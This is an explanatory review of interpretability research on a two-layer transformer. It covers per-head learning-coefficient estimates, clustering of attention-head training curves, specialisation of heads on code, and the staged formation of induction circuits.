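4. Check whether the token completes an induction pattern, then a bracket pattern, then a skip n-gram, then an n-gram, and stop at the first match.
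5. Label the head according to the pattern that accounts for the most tokens, and read through examples to check the label.

The previous-token and induction heads are first identified using scores from earlier work at Anthropic. The current-token head is identified by its attention, which is almost entirely on the current token. The remaining eleven heads are multigram heads.

| Type | Heads | What they help to predict |
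|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Repeated sequences, especially proper nouns (0:1) and dates (0:4) |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Several n-grams; its role is not well understood |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Repeated sequences, with 1:6 leaning towards code |
| Multigram, bracket-matching | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks (0:7, 1:5); "neither ... nor", "Why ... ?" (1:3) |
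| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Set phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce" (0:0), prices and "years ago" (1:0), news phrases (1:4) |

The labels differ in how well the evidence supports them. Bracket patterns account for 98 per cent of the selected tokens for head 1:5, but only 43 per cent for 1:3 and 23 per cent for 0:7. A head can get a label even if most of its tokens don't fit it. For example, a head counts as a bracket-matching head if 30 per cent of its tokens fit bracket patterns, 20 per cent fit n-grams, 10 per cent fit skip n-grams and 40 per cent fit none of these. The label for 0:7 depends heavily on manual inspection, which showed that the program had missed many quotation marks and bracket-like uses of spaces.

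Because the induction check comes first, a closing bracket inside a repeated phrase may count as induction. The n-gram check comes last and is the loosest, accepting any run of text from the token with the most attention to the predicted token, as long as that run appears at least twice among the head's 1,000 tokens. The boundaries between the multigram heads are therefore blurred. Wang and colleagues name 1:4 as the one head that mainly handles skip n-grams, but elsewhere list it among the heads almost entirely devoted to n-grams.

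The selected tokens are also extreme cases. If each sample is a full context of 1,024 tokens, the 1,000 most affected tokens are about one in every 100,000 tokens. If a head had a large effect on a few rare phrases and a small, useful effect on much ordinary text, this method would describe only the large effect.

Multigram heads are partly defined by exclusion. The other three types have a characteristic attention pattern, and any head without one is classed as a multigram head. The name has some justification, since ablating these heads tends to harm multigram prediction. But the current-token head also helps predict n-grams, so function alone doesn't distinguish multigram heads from the other types.

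### How the curves separate

Early in training, the heads' curves are similar. They then separate, and heads of the same type end up with curves that Wang and colleagues describe as alike in scale, shape and the timing of their peaks and troughs. The two induction heads finish at almost the same value. The multigram heads' coefficients begin to fall after LM2, which fits the suspicion that some parts of the network change more in LM3 than the small drop for the whole network suggests.

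Curves for first-layer heads rise to around 70, and those for second-layer heads to around 50. This difference doesn't show that first-layer heads store more, because the same amount of noise may do more damage in a first-layer head, where it reaches the output directly and also disturbs every head in the second layer. It is therefore safer to compare heads within the same layer.

Head 0:0's curve differs from those of the other first-layer multigram heads during LM1 to LM3. At step 8,500, the head spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, but it had largely stopped doing this by the end of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may explain its unusual curve. The table's labels describe the heads only at the final checkpoint, so part of a curve can cover a period when the head behaved differently.

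### Do the clusters match the types?

Anyone who colours the curves by type is likely to see groups, so Wang and colleagues also had clustering algorithms sort the curves without access to the labels. For each head, they joined its curve on the Pile and its curve on code from GitHub into one long list of numbers. They then sorted the eight heads in each layer with four algorithms:

- Euclidean K-means compares two curves checkpoint by checkpoint and forms groups around average curves.
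- K-means with dynamic time warping allows one curve to be stretched in time to match another.
- Hierarchical clustering starts with every head on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
- Shape-based K-means ignores differences in height and scale.

The user must choose the number of clusters. Three in the first layer and two in the second would be enough to reproduce the types, since the first layer has previous-token, current-token and multigram heads and the second has only induction and multigram heads.

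| Algorithm | First layer, three clusters | Second layer, two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean K-means | Matches the types | Matches the types |
| K-means with time warping | Current-token head joins the previous-token heads; multigram heads split | Bracket-matching heads join the induction heads |
| Hierarchical | Same as with time warping | Matches the types |
| Shape-based K-means | Matches the types | Matches the types |

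Euclidean K-means, the method chosen for the paper's main result, reproduces the types exactly. This would be unlikely by chance. If the eight second-layer heads were split at random into a pair and a group of six, the chance that the pair would be the two induction heads is 1 in 28. In the first layer, a random split into groups of five, two and one would have a 1 in 168 chance of matching the types.

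Those odds overstate the evidence, however, because the researchers made several choices in the analysis. They chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, which is hard to do impartially when you already know the types. They recommend a majority vote among the algorithms, with extra weight for the shape-based one. For three clusters in the first layer, the vote would tie, and the extra weight would decide it in favour of the division that matches the types.

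The usual scores for judging clusters, which measure how compact the groups are and how far apart they lie, give conflicting results for three clusters in the first layer. Two of the three scores are better for the division that mixes the types (0.48 against 0.43 on the silhouette score, and 20.4 against 10.5 on the Calinski–Harabasz index). The third, the Davies–Bouldin index, is better for the division that matches the types. Wang and colleagues consider all three scores unreliable with only eight curves per layer. They are probably right, but this leaves the number of clusters without independent support.

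The GitHub curves also make the claim harder to assess, because code contains many repeated sequences, which makes induction heads stand out. The result for the joined curves therefore does not show how well the Pile curves would do alone. The paper reports that the shape-based algorithm worked best on the Pile curves alone, but its detailed results are for the joined curves.

When the heads are divided into more clusters, the groups partly match what the heads do. With four clusters in the second layer, three of the algorithms group the bracket-matching heads 1:3 and 1:5 together, and they pair 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4. The token analysis doesn't clearly explain the last two pairs. In the first layer, the same three algorithms pair the bracket-matching head 0:7 with 0:6, which mostly predicts n-grams.

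The paper's text and plots are sometimes inconsistent here. According to the text, the first division in the first layer groups head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads, but in the plots all four algorithms group it with the other multigram heads.

### Memorised patterns and the final value

Clustering shows that heads with different jobs have different curves, but not that the curves measure complexity. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues counted how many different patterns each head had memorised and compared the count with the head's final coefficient.

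The count comes from the same 1,000 tokens as the labels. It includes every distinct n-gram, skip n-gram and pair of opening and closing marks that the program found. The totals range from near zero to about 160. Among multigram heads, those with higher counts tend to have higher final coefficients. A straight line accounts for 78 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 81 per cent in the second.

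In the second layer, this ordering matches an intuitive idea of complexity. Induction and bracket-matching heads, which follow short rules, tend to have low coefficients, and heads that store long lists of phrases have high ones. Among the second-layer multigram heads, head 1:0 has the most distinct patterns and head 1:5, which deals almost entirely with the few kinds of brackets, has the fewest. These results connect a low LLC to a simple function, which the general theory could not do.

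The evidence is weak, though, because there are only five multigram heads in the first layer and six in the second. If the two lines are fitted to those heads alone, unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong about 5 per cent of the time in the first layer and 1.5 per cent in the second. The count is also a rough proxy, because it covers only the most affected tokens and relies on a list of skip n-grams that the researchers compiled partly by reading examples. They say they probably missed quite a few.

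A more serious problem is that the estimate also depends on how often a head is useful. Suppose the patterns one head predicts became twice as common in the text, but the number of distinct patterns stayed the same. Disturbing the head would increase the loss by about twice as much, so the curvature in its weights would double. The theoretical LLC would stay the same, but the estimate would almost double in directions of low curvature.

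A head with a high estimate may therefore store many patterns, or it may handle patterns that come up often. The two probably go together, because a head that stores more phrases can use them more often. The final order of the heads is consistent with this, since it is close to the order from one kind of ablation, which measures only how much the model depends on each head. Comparing each head's coefficient with both its pattern count and its effect on the loss could separate the two explanations, but six heads are too few for this.

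### Three more training runs

Results from one run might depend on its random starting weights, so Wang and colleagues trained the same model three more times from different starting weights and measured every head again. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so heads with the same number can develop different roles in different runs. For example, the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7 in the original run and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth.

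Each of the four runs produced one current-token head. Two runs produced two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two produced one of each. The remaining heads in every run appear to be multigram heads.

For these runs, the researchers kept the shape-based clusters from the original run and assigned each new head to the cluster its curve most resembled. This is a fairer test than the original clustering because the clusters were already fixed.

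| Run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction | First layer, three clusters | Second layer, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | Multigram head 0:4 joins the current-token head | Matches |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | Current-token head joins most of the multigram heads; two of those form their own cluster | Matches |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | Matches | Matches |

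In the second layer, the clusters separated the induction heads from the rest in all three runs. Picking the same number of heads at random would do this in all three runs about once in 1,800 tries. This supports the idea that induction heads have a recognisable history better than the original match did, although the GitHub curves again contribute to the result.

The first layer transfers less well, with a complete match only in run 4. The paper's account of run 2 contradicts its plot. According to the text, the clustering misclassified one of the previous-token heads as a current-token head. In the plot, the misplaced head is a multigram head, and the run's only previous-token head has its own cluster.

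The pattern counts and the finer labels, such as "bracket-matching", come only from the original run, so the evidence linking a head's coefficient to what it has memorised is still limited to eleven heads from one network.

Hoogland and colleagues found the LM3 stage in all five of their runs, but Wang and colleagues report that the LLC of the whole network never falls in some of their new runs. The different sampler settings may be the reason, since the fall also flattens out for some datasets when they measure the original run with the new settings. The LLCs of the multigram heads, however, start to fall after LM2 in every run. That decline seems to be the more reliable finding, and whether it appears in the LLC of the whole network seems to depend on the other components.

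### A theory of diverging heads

None of this explains why heads that start alike become different. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, derive mathematically how this happens in a much simpler model, which has one attention layer and must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise.

Each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, which is a weighted sum of a few hidden directions. The weights change from sequence to sequence, but the directions stay the same. Each head h has a single vector $k_h$. It scores every token by its dot product with $k_h$, converts the scores into attention weights with softmax, and uses them to average the tokens. The model's output is the plain average over all heads, and the model is trained to reproduce the token that contains the signal.

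When D is very large, a few numbers are enough to describe the whole course of training. The most important is the alignment of head h with hidden direction f:

$$m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f$$

Training then has two phases. In the first, all heads turn towards the average signal and stay practically identical. The time this takes does not depend on D. In the second, the heads separate along directions in which the signal varies across sequences, after a time that grows as log D. In a simulation with D = 10,000 and two heads, the first phase began at about time 1 and the heads separated at about time 10.

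The delay comes from symmetry. If all the heads were equal, they would receive the same gradient and stay equal. Only small random differences can separate them. In the relevant directions, these differences start at a size of about 1/√D and grow exponentially, so the time they take to become large is proportional to the logarithm of √D.

The heads separate in steps, first along the direction in which the signal varies most, then along the next, with pauses in between. With three directions and eight heads, ordinary softmax heads tend towards the eight possible combinations of plus and minus signs, one sign per direction, rather than taking one direction each. Which head gets which combination depends on the starting weights.

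The two-layer language model is similar in several ways. Its curves start alike and separate later, it learns simple patterns before complicated ones, and different heads take the same role in different runs. Sagitova and colleagues cite the language-model results as an example of easy-first learning.

The resemblance is only loose, however. Heads that start from the same kind of random weights would have similar LLC curves at first under almost any theory, so the early similarity is no evidence for a common phase of learning. The theory also doesn't include a calculation of the LLC, and it can't describe induction heads, which need two layers. Its model has no residual stream or output matrices. The proof of the second phase assumes small starting weights and a weak average signal, although simulations show the same behaviour outside that range.

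Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the time to separation is proportional to log(√D/η), where η is the size of the starting weights. One could test whether the same mechanism operates in the language model by training it from smaller starting weights. If it does, the heads' curves should separate later, and each tenfold reduction in η should add about the same delay.

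## Measuring against one kind of data

The curves for single heads don't show which kind of text each head is used for. A head with an estimate of 40 on the Pile could have that value because of news phrases, computer code, or both. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues keep the checkpoint fixed and change the text on which they measure the loss.

### Replacing the training distribution

Let q be the training distribution and q′ some other distribution of text, such as code from GitHub. Write ℓ′ for the population loss on q′. The data-refined LLC uses ℓ′ in place of ℓ in the volume definition. Researchers can combine this with the restriction to one head. If v stands for the head's weights and u\* for the frozen rest of the network, let $\mathrm{vol}_{V,q'}(t)$ be the volume of the settings v near v\* with $\ell'(u^*,v)-\ell'(u^*,v^*)<t$. The weight- and data-refined LLC is then

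$$\lambda(w^*;V,q') = -\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}_{V,q'}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}_{V,q'}(t)}$$

There are therefore four versions of the coefficient:

| Weights that may vary | Loss on the training text | Loss on a chosen text |
|---|---|---|
| All | LLC | Data-refined LLC |
| One head | Weight-refined LLC | Weight- and data-refined LLC |

The sampler must now both draw the batches for its gradient steps from q′ and average the loss on q′. If the gradient steps used the Pile and only the average used code, the result would measure how much the loss on code rises under weight perturbations that barely raise the loss on the Pile. The argument that turns an average loss into a volume exponent would then no longer apply.

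Wang and colleagues interpret the result as the amount of information in a head about the patterns that occur in q′. Suppose a head has three weights, a, b and c. Weight a serves a pattern found only in prose, b serves one found only in code, and c serves one found in both. If the excess loss is a² + c² on prose and b² + c² on code, the LLC is 1 on each. On a mixture of the two it is 3/2, because all three weights affect the loss. The LLCs for prose and code add up to 2, which is more than the LLC for the mixture, because c contributes to both.

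In this example, neither part has a higher LLC than the whole. This holds generally if the checkpoint is a local minimum for each part of the training text. If a share p of the text is code, the excess loss on the mixture is at least p times the excess loss on code, so any nearby weights within a tolerance t on the mixture are within t/p on code. The low-loss region for the mixture therefore fits inside a low-loss region for code, and can't shrink more slowly than that region as t goes to zero. So the true LLC on code is at most the true LLC on the mixture, however small p is.

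The estimates can violate this limit because they also depend on how often a pattern occurs. A head's estimate on code therefore partly measures how much the model uses that head on code.

### When the checkpoint is not a minimum for the new data

The definition requires the ball around v\* to be small enough that no setting inside it has a lower loss on q′ than v\*. Such a ball exists only if the checkpoint is a local minimum for the new data, at least in the weights that may vary.

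A network trained on a mixture will usually fail this condition, even at the end of a perfect training run. Training stops improving the average loss when the slopes on different kinds of text cancel, which can happen without any of them being zero. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss is w²/2 on prose and (w − 1)²/2 on code. If a tenth of the training text is code, the average loss is lowest at w = 0.1. This is close to the best value for prose, w = 0, but the loss on code still has a slope of −0.9 there.

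A sampler that starts at w = 0.1 and follows the loss on code will drift towards w = 1. The loss falls below its starting value, so the estimate is negative. With perfect sampling at the settings for single heads (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), it is −2.9, whereas at w = 1 it would be 0.07. Ignoring the condition and applying the volume formula doesn't help, because the exponent is then 1 whatever the head has learned. On a slope, the weights whose loss is within t of the checkpoint's form a slab with thickness proportional to t.

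This kind of mismatch therefore lowers the estimate, so a low estimate on new data may mean that the head holds little information about those data or that the checkpoint lies on a slope of the loss for them. One of Wang and colleagues' three extra training runs shows a sign of the second problem. Its plot for second-layer heads on GitHub extends down to −5, so presumably at least one estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

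In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) break a distribution over sequences into component patterns, called modes, and rank them by size. They show that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. In practice, the estimate therefore describes a simplified distribution without the small modes, and it can be reliable even if the checkpoint isn't an exact minimum of the loss on the full distribution. This helps when two datasets differ only in small modes, but it helps less with code and prose, which differ enough for a head to specialise in one of them.

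### Heads on code

Wang and colleagues predicted that multigram heads would have lower estimates on GitHub code than on the Pile, because many of the phrases these heads have memorised rarely occur in code. They also predicted that induction heads would have higher estimates on GitHub, because programs constantly repeat variable names and pieces of syntax. Both predictions were correct for the second-layer heads of the two-layer model.

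The measurement also distinguished the two induction heads. On the Pile, heads 1:6 and 1:7 finish training with almost the same estimate. On GitHub code, 1:6 ends up clearly higher, and the two heads' curves peak at different times. This led to the further prediction that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code.

The fall for multigram heads is weaker evidence than the rise for induction heads. A slope in the loss on code would also lower the estimates for multigram heads, so they could fall even if the heads were as useful on code as on prose. The rise for induction heads can't be explained by a slope, which would lower their estimates too. But the rise can't be read literally as more information. The full Pile includes source code, and if the checkpoint were a minimum for every part of the training text, no head's true LLC could be higher on code than on the whole Pile.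 The most likely explanation is that induction patterns are more common in code, so disturbing an induction head raises the loss more there.

Frequency is enough to support the word "specialisation" in a modest sense, since a head that matters more on code than on other text does serve code in particular. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the induction heads, informally, as "differentially more important for predicting code than natural language". About the origin of the difference, they write only that code may have significantly influenced 1:6.

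To check the prediction about 1:6, they ablated each induction head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for 1:6 contain more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 contain more ordinary language. The check is usefully independent because it changes a head's output instead of its weights, and its examples come from the training text instead of the GitHub dataset.

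This is still a weak test because the evidence consists of selected examples, which the researchers describe as tending to have a "more syntactic or structural flavor". That judgement is subjective, and the people making it already knew which head was supposed to favour code. The examples also come from the small number of tokens on which each head matters most. A stronger test would ablate 1:6 and 1:7 separately and compare the average rise in loss on GitHub with the average rise on the Pile. If 1:6 specialises in code, the ratio of the GitHub rise to the Pile rise should be higher for 1:6 than for 1:7. Adding ordinary prose with many brackets and symbols could help separate the effect of code from that of punctuation in general.

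### The whole model on other corpora

Wang and colleagues also measured the whole network on several other datasets, without restricting the weights.

| Group | Datasets | Curve compared with the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| General corpora | TinyStories (simple synthetic stories), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | Similar shape at a different height |
| Scientific abstracts from arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science, economics | Similar shape, with a deeper and longer fall around LM3 |
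| Human languages | English, French, Spanish | Similar shape at a different height |
| Programming languages | Python, C, HTML | Different shape |

Most of the curves look like the original shifted up or down, but the curve for code shows the development of induction more prominently. The human languages all use the Latin alphabet because the model's small vocabulary handles other scripts poorly.

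The similar shapes suggest that the broad stages are not specific to the Pile. The shapes are less informative about what the model has learned about each subject. Much of what it learns early, such as how to finish a common word, is useful in almost any English text, so one would expect the same rises in every English dataset. A whole-model curve also combines heads whose readings change in opposite directions, as the second-layer heads do on code.

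Among the four scientific fields, mathematics has the highest estimates, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Wang and colleagues say this order doesn't surprise them, but don't explain why. Mathematical writing may have the most complex structure and economics the least. Alternatively, the fields may differ in how often they repeat symbols, or in how the small vocabulary splits their technical terms. A field that was rare in the training text could also have a lower estimate just because the checkpoint is further from a minimum for it. The ranking of four datasets isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

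### The moved boundary of LM3

On some of the new curves, LM3 does not appear where it did on the original. In the original measurement, the estimate fell from step 6,500 to step 8,500. On TinyStories, the human languages and the programming languages, this fall flattens out. On the remaining datasets, it comes earlier, from about step 5,500 to step 8,000.

Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sampler rather than the data. They had raised nβ from 23 to 30 since the earlier study (whose own list of settings gives 21.7 rather than 23). The results on the Pile support their view, because the fall comes earlier there too, although neither the text distribution nor the checkpoints had changed. Chen and Murfet's theory also makes an effect of nβ plausible, since it describes the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial" that determines how much detail of the loss landscape the estimate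 picks up.

However, the pull towards the checkpoint, γ, changed as well, from 100 to 200. A direction contributes half its proper amount when its curvature equals γ/nβ, which rose from about 4.6 to 6.7. So although a higher nβ alone would make the estimate more sensitive to weakly curved directions, the two changes together make it less sensitive. Measuring the Pile again with only one setting changed would show which one moves the boundary.

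Moderate changes to the sampler settings can shift a boundary by 500 to 1,000 steps or flatten it altogether. A difference of that size between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model learned them at different times, unless it persists across several settings.

### A trained model as the source of data

A dataset such as GitHub contains many kinds of pattern at once. To isolate simpler ones, Wang and colleagues use the predictions of a smaller trained transformer as the data. They train a reference model M in the same way as the two-layer model, but with one attention layer or none, and then measure how closely the two-layer model's predictions match it:

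$$\ell_n(w;M)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(S^i_{\le k})\,\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid S^i_{\le k})\big)$$

Here $S^i_{\le k}$ is the first k tokens of the i-th sequence, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the sum, which must be a slip, since it would reward disagreement.)

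The more literal method would have M generate text and then calculate the ordinary loss on it. For a given context, the expected loss on a token drawn from M equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on M, which cancels when the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss. Using the divergence therefore gives the same result on average for each context, without the computation and noise of generating tokens. The two methods still use different contexts, because the divergence is calculated on contexts from real text, not from M.

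Each reference model isolates what its architecture can learn:

| Reference model | What it can predict | Stage that it highlights |
|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | Bigrams | LM1 |
| One attention layer | Bigrams and simple multigrams, but not induction patterns | LM2 |

If the reference model with no attention layers had learned the bigram frequencies perfectly, the divergence from it would equal the bigram score from the stage analysis minus that score's lowest possible value. With the reference model, researchers can therefore use a behavioural score as a loss function and estimate an LLC for it.

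A one-layer reference is harder to replace with a score, because nobody has a complete list of the multigrams that such a model has learned. Its main attraction is that it lets researchers ask how much of a head's information concerns simple multigrams without first listing them. Wang and colleagues later use it to study the first-layer heads.

The condition about minima is a particular problem here because a good two-layer model should not match a weaker model's predictions. If it uses the words before "Associated" to predict that "with" comes next, its prediction improves but its divergence from a bigram reference rises. Any change that made the model stop using those earlier words would reduce the divergence, so the model is not at a minimum of it.

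The two-layer model's bigram score reaches its minimum near the end of LM1 and then rises, so further training increases a loss of this kind. The same presumably happens with the one-layer reference model once induction heads form. A falling curve against a reference model can therefore mean either that a head has lost simple patterns or that the network has learned more than the reference model, and the estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

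### Choosing a dataset and controlling for difficulty

A good dataset differs from the training text in one known respect and otherwise resembles it. It should ideally come from the training text, so that the checkpoint has had some opportunity to adapt to it. Before sampling, researchers should count how often the relevant patterns occur. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structural Inference* for the same kind of two-layer model. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which include court opinions, patents and emails, and calculated the shares that complete an induction pattern, close a bracket or end a word. Such counts would show whether GitHub differs from the Pile mainly in its induction patterns or in several respects.

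Editing the data can sharpen the contrast. For example, replacing each repeated variable name in a program with a new name would remove many induction patterns but leave most of the punctuation. If the reading for 1:6 stayed high on the edited code, repetition would not be the reason.

It is also worth checking how far the checkpoint is from a minimum for the chosen data. The warning signs are the same as on the training text: a large gradient in the head's weights, or a chain whose loss drops below its starting value. If the checkpoint is too far from a minimum, researchers can use it as the reference model, which makes it an exact minimum on any dataset. The result then measures how tightly the weights determine the model's present behaviour on those data, whether or not that behaviour is correct. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter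 Scale* takes this approach for a bracket-matching task in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The paper also reports that standard sampling in this larger model moves each weight by several times its own size, so researchers still need to check how far the chain travels, whichever loss they use.

Another solution is to change the data only slightly. Baker and colleagues consider a mixture of the Pile with a small share h of another dataset, and calculate how a head's average excess loss responds as h increases from zero:

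$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \Delta L\big]$$

In this formula, φ is the rise in the Pile loss when only the head's weights vary, angle brackets denote an average over the local posterior, and ΔL is the loss on the new dataset minus the loss on the Pile. They call χ a susceptibility and describe it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The covariance uses only samples from the posterior for the Pile, so the checkpoint does not have to be a minimum for the new data. Each additional dataset also takes little extra compute, because the same sampled weights are reused. *Structural Inference* and its successor, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), also calculate susceptibilities for single tokens, so they don't have to treat a whole dataset as one kind of text.

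The remaining problem is that some datasets give higher or lower readings for every head because of their overall difficulty, regardless of specialisation. For instance, suppose a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary has a loss of 8.5 nats. A model with a loss of 6 nats on one dataset and 4 nats on another is 2.5 nats below that level on the first and 4.5 nats below it on the second. The same disturbance may then raise the loss less on the first, harder dataset.

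The simplest control is to compare heads with one another on each dataset. Suppose one head's reading drops from 40 on the Pile to 30 on code, and another's from 24 to 18. Both fall by a quarter, so a common factor could explain the change, but not if the second reading had instead risen to 27. Researchers can apply this to a whole layer by subtracting the layer's median percentage change from each head's. The GitHub result passes a basic version of this test, since the readings for the second-layer multigram heads and induction heads move in opposite directions.

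A common factor can dominate the measurements, as it did in Baker and colleagues' data. They arranged the susceptibilities in a table with one row per token and one column per head, standardised each column, and looked for the main patterns of variation. In the second layer, a single pattern, nearly the same for all heads, explains 99.1 per cent of the variance. The pattern that separates the induction heads from the multigram heads explains only 0.39 per cent, although the corresponding pattern appeared in all four training runs they examined. They also advise against reading much into differences in the size of the response between datasets, because a dataset further from the Pile will produce a larger response by default.

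Measuring the same heads on two random samples of the Pile would show how large a difference can arise by chance. A difference between the Pile and another dataset would be evidence of specialisation only if it clearly exceeded this baseline.

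## Following induction heads as they form

Induction heads are a good test case for the single-head curves because researchers know how these heads work and can tell when they form without using the LLC. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in the layer below it, and the two form an induction circuit.

### The circuit on a repeated name

One of Hoogland and colleagues' text samples contains the name "Dursley", which the model's small vocabulary splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose that the name has appeared once and the model has now reached a second "D". The circuit predicts "urs" in four steps:

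1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head (0:1 or 0:4) attends to the "D" just before it. It adds a vector to the residual stream at "urs" that identifies "D" as the previous token.
2. At the second "D", an induction head (1:6 or 1:7) computes its query from the current token, "D".
3. The induction head computes a key for every earlier position. The key at the first "urs" includes the information from step 1, so it matches the query and gets a high score.
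4. The induction head therefore attends to the first "urs" and copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the second "D", which makes "urs" the likely next token.

At the second "urs", the same steps lead to "ley".

The circuit needs two layers because of step 1. Without that step, the residual stream at the first "urs" contains nothing about "D". A head that matched on "D" would attend to the first "D" itself and copy the wrong token.

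### Four ways to measure the circuit

The composition score measures how well one head can read what another has written. Let $W_{OV}$ be the product of a head's output and value matrices, which determines what it writes, and let $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ be the combined matrix that determines its attention scores. For a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

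where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This version is called K-composition because it concerns what reaches the second head's keys, as in step 3. Two other versions cover its queries and its values.

The score lies between 0 and 1, but even a strong connection can have a low score. With 256 numbers in the residual stream, two heads with unrelated weights score about 0.06. If each head used all 32 of its directions equally, a perfect overlap would score only 0.18. The score depends only on the weights, so it can reveal a possible connection before it affects any prediction, but it can't show that the model uses the connection.

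The previous-token matching score measures step 1. Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 random tokens and recorded how much a head attends from the last token to the one before it. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well just by responding to familiar phrases.

The prefix-matching score measures steps 3 and 4. It uses 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, each with a token [A] in the first half, a token [B] right after it, and a second [A] in the second half. Hoogland and colleagues define the score as the attention from the second [A] back to the first [A]. This is probably a slip, because an induction head has to attend to [B] to copy it, and Wang and colleagues say that it does.

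The in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, measures the effect on the model's predictions. Hoogland and colleagues average it over 100,000 sequences. It is the least specific of the four measures, because anything that helps the model use a long context lowers it. It can also fall without any improvement in the model's predictions. If the loss at the 500th token stays at 3.5 nats while the loss at the 50th rises from 4.0 to 4.2, the score falls from −0.5 to −0.7.

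### The order of events

| Stage | Composition | Attention | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2 (steps 900–6,500) | 1:6 and 1:7 begin to compose with first-layer heads | Previous-token attention rises slightly in some first-layer heads | No clear sign of induction |
| LM3 (6,500–8,500) | 1:6 and 1:7 continue to compose with 0:1 and 0:4 | Previous-token matching rises in 0:1 and 0:4 | No large change in the in-context learning score |
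| LM4 (8,500–17,000) | Composition with 0:1 and 0:4 continues, while composition with other first-layer heads declines | Previous-token matching keeps rising; prefix matching rises in 1:6 and 1:7 | The in-context learning score drops |

Composition comes first, near the start of LM2. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in attention patterns or output, but this is slightly too strong, since they also report the small rise in previous-token attention during LM2. At first, the future induction heads compose with first-layer heads more generally, and only later does the connection narrow to the two previous-token heads.

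Each half of the circuit could probably start developing before the other existed because it was already useful for something else. A previous-token head does nothing for induction until a later head uses its output, and an induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head has written something. But according to Wang and colleagues' ablations, heads 0:1 and 0:4 were already helping to predict simple n-grams at step 8,500, which attention to the previous token helps with directly. The future induction heads were helping with simple multigrams at that point.

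The evidence that induction heads form during LM4 is fairly strong. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores measure different things, and both change during this stage, while the LLC rises. In the text samples, the model also gets better at completing "Dursley" after the name's first appearance. A one-layer model is a useful comparison because it can't build the induction circuit. The two-layer model's behaviour begins to diverge from the one-layer model's around LM3.

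There is less evidence for treating LM3 as the stage in which previous-token heads form. The matching score rises through both LM3 and LM4, so it doesn't justify a boundary at step 8,500. Previous-token heads also formed in the runs where the whole-model LLC never fell, which weakens the case further. Either their formation doesn't cause the LLC to fall, or other parts of the network can hide the fall.

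### One induction head before the other

Both induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, form in LM4 according to the whole-model stages, but their weight- and data-refined LLC curves differ in timing. On GitHub code, the curve for 1:7 reaches both its inflection point and its peak several thousand steps earlier than the curve for 1:6.

To check this, Wang and colleagues measured when each head began to improve the model's predictions. The ordinary in-context learning score combines the effects of both heads, so they recalculated the score at each checkpoint with one of the two heads ablated. With 1:7 ablated, any remaining drop in the score should come mostly from 1:6, and vice versa.

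| Head or heads allowed to vary in the LLC estimate | In-context learning score for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1:7 | With 1:6 ablated | The LLC peak coincides with the drop |
| 1:6 | With 1:7 ablated | The LLC peak coincides with the drop, several thousand steps later |
| Both together | With neither ablated | The LLC peak coincides with the end of the drop |

All three comparisons agree, so the gap between the two peaks is unlikely to be just sampling noise. Ablation is a reasonably independent check.

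However, the two kinds of measurement would probably change at the same time even if the estimates were a poor measure of complexity, because an estimate also rises as the model comes to depend more on a head. A rising curve for head 1:7 can therefore show when the head develops, but not that it has become more complex. Dependence alone doesn't readily explain why the curves later fall, since the heads remain useful.

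The ablations also don't explain the delay. They remove a head from a finished checkpoint, whereas 1:6 developed in a network that already contained 1:7. 1:7 may have learned to handle the most common kinds of repetition first, leaving 1:6 to learn from the remaining errors. Many of those errors may have been in code, on which 1:6 later specialised. Alternatively, 1:6 may have started from less favourable random weights. If the first explanation is right, 1:6 should form earlier in a run where 1:7 is disabled from the start.

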